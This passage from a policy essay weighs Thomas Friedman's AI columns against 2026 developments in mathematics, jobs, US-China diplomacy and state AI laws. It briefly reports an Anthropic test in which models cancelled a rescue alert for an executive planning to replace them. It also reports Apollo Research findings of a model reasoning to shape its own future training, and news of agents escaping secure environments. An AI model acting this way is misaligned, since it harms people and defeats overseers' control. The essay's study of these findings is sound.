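Mathematics has moved just as fast. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science covered the result and a dispute over credit for the method in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Mundie had predicted discoveries "that have never been attainable before across every domain". He was right about mathematics, though Friedman could not have known that from the museum demonstration.

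AI use has also grown quickly, to more than a billion people, and businesses pay heavily for it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

Employment has changed much less. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November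 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the drop elsewhere. Even if AI explains all of the 19 per cent gap in the Stanford result, that gap is serious for people starting out in those jobs but falls well short of a change in how everyone works.

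### Slow adoption and the electric motor

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had offered a reason to expect this gap between capability and employment. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions change, so a hospital may change its routines only every few years even if a model can improve every month.

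Hospitals also have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

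They compare AI with electricity, the standard example of what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The economic historian Paul David described electricity's slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric light had reached only about 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, by which time just over half of that power was electric.

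The delay arose because factories had been built for steam power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new factories, new skills and new ways of managing, and few owners would scrap a sound building to make the change.

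This is very close to Friedman's idea of a Promethean moment, in which everything has to change together. He treats that as a reason to expect upheaval soon. But the more things have to change at once, the longer the change takes, which is why the gains in the factories took forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for fast invention, so the recent proofs and time horizons do not refute them. But the lag in adoption could be far shorter than forty years if AI does part of the adapting. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and can use existing programs much as an employee does.

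Mathematics suggests how quickly AI can change a field. The theoretical computer science conference STOC had about 800 submissions across its two previous editions, but its public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. Its organisers now limit each author to five papers and require a video of an author explaining each one (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and about 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen within a couple of months.

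In mathematics, research, publishing and careers are all changing together. But a computer can check a proof, and a wrong proof rarely hurts anybody. Most work has neither advantage, and a model that finishes a long task half the time is still far from able to run a hospital ward or a factory. Friedman was right that the technology would be momentous, though his evidence was poor. Four years after ChatGPT, his claim that it would change everything is still a forecast, and the change has been much more sudden and widespread in mathematics than in the labour market.

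## Can the coalitions Friedman called for govern AI?

Friedman modeled his coalitions on nature and small American towns. He told Reeves in their 2020 interview that left and right were a response to the industrial revolution, when voters divided over how far the state should protect people from the market. He thought this division no longer matched people's lives. His example was a Pittsburgh steelworker who sides with the union from Monday to Friday, but drives for Uber on Saturday, rents out a room on Airbnb on Sunday and wants no regulation of either. Ecosystems cope with a changing climate because many species form networks and adapt together, and Friedman believed thriving towns did the same.

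A coalition usually starts with an urgent problem in a town, such as the loss of its factory. People step forward to solve it, whether or not they hold office. Businesses, schools, charities, social entrepreneurs and local government then join together, and their one rule is that everyone sets politics aside and asks only "What works?"

Friedman lists what the thriving towns have in common, but he doesn't say whether the failing towns next door had tried coalitions too. Perhaps people find it easier to cooperate in a town that is doing well.

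Even if Friedman is right about towns, only part of the method suits AI. Knowledge about AI is scattered, as it is in a town. Companies know what their models can do, governments have legal powers and secret intelligence, and teachers and doctors see what happens when people use the models. But townspeople also share a place, so if the town declines, the banker's house loses value along with the teacher's. In AI, a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and rival states fear each other's success.

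A town also already has a council, courts and police, so its coalition can work without powers of its own. A coalition of superpowers and AI companies has no such institutions to rely on, and in the March 2023 column Friedman names nobody to convene it, settle its disagreements or punish a member who breaks a promise.

"What works?" is also harder to answer for AI. A town can try a training scheme, see within a few years whether people found jobs, and copy a neighbour's scheme if they didn't. Friedman's model depends on such failures, and he imagines Mother Nature saying, "I kill all my failures." Countries can learn this way about AI fraud or faulty medical software, but not about a disaster that affects all of them at once.

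### The nuclear comparison

Friedman uses nuclear technology mainly as a contrast with AI. He sharpened the contrast in September 2025 in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, writing that nation-states had exclusively "developed, owned and regulated" nuclear weapons technology. This is an exaggeration. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for America's wartime bomb, and private utilities later owned nuclear power stations. Governments kept control by hiring, licensing and inspecting the companies, so private development doesn't by itself put AI beyond control.

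The more important difference is that a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country can make only in reactors and large industrial plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty offered them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the material in its plants, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

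Friedman's verdict on these controls, "not perfectly but not bad", is fair. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. But only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 could have them by 1975.

A finished AI model is a file. Anyone who has it can copy it, and once a company has published it, no inspector can get it back. But training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could find and count both. There are also few companies at the frontier, although Friedman describes AI companies as "scattered across the globe".

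So chips are something like a scarce material for AI, but they are harder to inspect than uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, but a hall full of chips looks much the same whether it is used to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model. Engineers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any limit on chips would need regular revision.

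Both sides must also want a limit. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, opposed a nuclear-style freeze because a lead in AI could be permanent. During the Cold War, America could catch up by building more missiles, but an AI system that helps build its successor might keep its owner ahead for good. Thiessen relies on the president of Anduril, a defence company that develops AI-driven systems and so has an interest in avoiding a freeze. If the argument is right, it explains why neither country will slow down alone. It also gives both a reason to want a joint limit, since neither can be sure of winning. But they would need very good inspections, because a little cheating could decide the race.

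### From misuse to superintelligence

In May 2023, six weeks after the Promethean column, Friedman described AI and climate change as two "Pandora's boxes". In Hesiod's story, Zeus sends Pandora as punishment for Prometheus's theft of fire, a punishment that the earlier column left out.

In October 2024 Friedman endorsed Kamala Harris for president, largely because of AI. He cited her background in law enforcement, her links with Silicon Valley and her work on AI as vice-president. The endorsement fits poorly with his view that party politics is the wrong way to govern AI, though a coalition needs someone to convene it and a president could do that. Harris lost, so it is unknown whether she would have built such a coalition.

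In 2023, Friedman worried about people misusing AI. By September 2025, he expected superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds, and called AI "quadruple use" instead of dual use. A person can use a robot to mow a lawn or to tear up a neighbour's, and the robot may one day choose between the two itself. Considering the AI's own choices corrects the biggest omission in the Promethean column.

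Friedman also sees trade as a reason for rivals to cooperate. If the best artificial hip in the world were Chinese and contained Chinese AI that constantly collected data about its owner's body, he would refuse it unless America and China had agreed on rules for such devices. He argues that as AI spreads into every product, each will raise the worries that TikTok raises now, until America can sell China only soybeans and China can sell America only soy sauce. Trade is a better motive than goodwill, but governments can also respond to distrust by banning foreign products and accepting the cost. Friedman acknowledges this possibility and calls it "digital autarky".

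### The trust adjudicator

His answer to the distrust is Mundie's "trust adjudicator", a referee inside every AI system that the United States, China and any partners build. It would work like this:

1. A person or an AI system proposes an action, such as moving money out of an account.
2. Before anything happens, the adjudicator checks the action against written law. Each country keeps its own laws, and a product obeys those of the country it operates in.
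3. Where no written law applies, the adjudicator turns to "doxa", a Greek term that Mundie uses for widely shared beliefs about honesty, fairness and respect for life.
4. The system carries out the action only if it passes.

Three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, would negotiate the details. Friedman borrows this method from American and Soviet nuclear arms talks, although his column calls AI "a completely different story". Countries that complied could trade within a "zone of trusted AI".

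The basic mechanism is sensible, and banks already use software that blocks suspicious payments before they go through. But a bank knows its customer's habits, while a general referee would often lack the facts it needs. For example, a transfer out of a man's account may be theft, or it may be his daughter paying his bills with his permission.

The adjudicator also doesn't solve the problem of trust. An American who distrusts the software in a Chinese-made artificial hip has the same reason to distrust the adjudicator in it, unless someone independent can inspect the code and every later update. Criminals would remove the adjudicator from any model they could download, and openly available models are among Friedman's chief worries.

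Mundie's first principle is that "Only AI can regulate AI", because people are too slow. Software must do some of the checking, but if advanced AI may pursue its own goals, Mundie needs to explain why the AI regulating it would not do the same.

The column describes only one experiment and gives little evidence that it worked. To teach a large language model "rudimentary moral and ethical reasoning", Mundie and a few colleagues trained it on 200 fables from two countries. Mundie said the results showed promise, but Friedman reports no test, no score and no comparison with a model without that training. The ordinary training data of large language models already includes a great many fables. A model that can explain why lying is wrong may still produce lies, so the experiment needed to measure how the model behaved after the training.

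The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the reasoning behind the proposal that month in her essay "Magical Thinking on AI". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that Friedman credited AI with mysterious powers when its abilities come from human data and fairly simple mechanisms. She disputed two of his examples and wanted people rather than machines to lead the regulation.

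One example was translation. Mundie told Friedman that companies discovered one day that their models could translate, "without anyone ever programming it to do so". Mitchell's explanation is that the models learned this from their training data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, had already found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in the training text of PaLM, a Google model. Models trained without such bilingual text translated worse, though the difference was smaller for larger models. Mitchell is therefore right that there was no magic, though nobody wrote rules for turning English into German, as Mundie says. Mundie also compares the model to a child in a multilingual home, which is close to Mitchell's explanation.

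The other, more serious example is an Anthropic experiment in which AI models learned that an executive who planned to replace them was lying unconscious in a dangerously hot server room. More than half cancelled the rescue alert, although their instructions were to cancel only false alarms. Friedman concluded that models are "getting better at scheming against us". One experiment cannot show a trend, and *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's own account, described the scenario as extremely contrived and reported no such behaviour in real use.

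Mitchell attributes such behaviour to training data, which is plausible, since people have written many stories about machines that resist replacement. But that origin doesn't make the behaviour safe, because cancelling a rescue does the same harm even if the system is imitating a film.

Later evidence supports Friedman's worry about control, though not his talk of a "new species". *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by Apollo Research in October 2026, reported that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political group that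 campaigns for AI guardrails, pointed to news reports of AI agents that had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

### Two presidents and seven companies

Friedman's list of partners shrank in 2026. In April he responded to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, and in May he called on the American and Chinese governments to work with seven AI companies. The educators, social entrepreneurs and moral philosophers of 2023 were no longer central. A smaller group is easier to convene, but this one would be making a deal among the most powerful players, and it no longer much resembles a town.

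flyingpenguin objected that Friedman was proposing cooperation in the same week as Washington was restricting exports of chips to China. The tension is real, though it doesn't make a deal impossible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles while they were still building them.

Friedman's next warning, *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026), appeared just before Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington in September. It opened with Donald Trump's prediction in 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously go away by April. In a summary above its translation, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026), the Argentine newspaper La Nación described the column as a call for Trump and Xi to contain AI before a crisis forced them to act too late.

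After the visit, he blamed Trump directly. In a column of 29 September, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026), he accused "A.I. tech bros" of having "effectively paid" Trump and his party to leave their industry alone. This is a serious problem for his theory, because a town benefits when business and government work closely, but a government can be too close to a business it has to police.

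### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December and discussed AI each time. In May, in Beijing, they agreed to start official talks about it, but Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project saw only "uncertain promise" in the new channels for dialogue.

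The September meeting between Trump and Xi looked more like Friedman's proposal. *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders* (Wang, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai were due at the dinner. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

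A channel for communicating about AI incidents is useful, but it doesn't limit AI. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an encouraging precedent, since it came nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. An AI channel could likewise be an early step toward limits, though governments may have less than nine years to agree on them.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but didn't define it, which will matter if they ever try to restrict it. On the same day, an American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS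 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved.

Friedman was right that the two countries would find reasons to talk about AI even as they competed. But they have not agreed to any inspections or to anything like a trust adjudicator.

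### Coalitions and laws

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the closest thing to the coalition Friedman called for in 2023. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Call has the two weaknesses one would expect from Friedman's design. The rivals who matter most can stay out, and nobody can compel those who join.

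Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The framework would have far more members than the Paris Call, but so far Guterres has only called for it.

The firmest rules have come from American states, through ordinary legislation. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York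 RAISE Act* (November 2026). In 2028, Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws are modest: they mostly require companies to disclose their own safety plans, and they cannot settle any issue between the United States and China. But they specify who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't, which Friedman's coalition never did. They also came out of party politics, in three states that Democrats control, although Friedman had called left-right politics the wrong tool.

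Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has himself asked for regulation to slow all the leading American developers, because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in Krugman, 2026, *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*). His company might gain from rules that bind its competitors, but the reasoning holds whoever offers it. Most people in a town can keep an agreement even if one shopkeeper refuses to join, but a single AI company that refuses can pressure all the others to abandon theirs.

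A coalition can still help write the rules. After Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Legislators, who alone could make the companies comply, drew on the group's report for much of the thinking behind the law he signed a year later.
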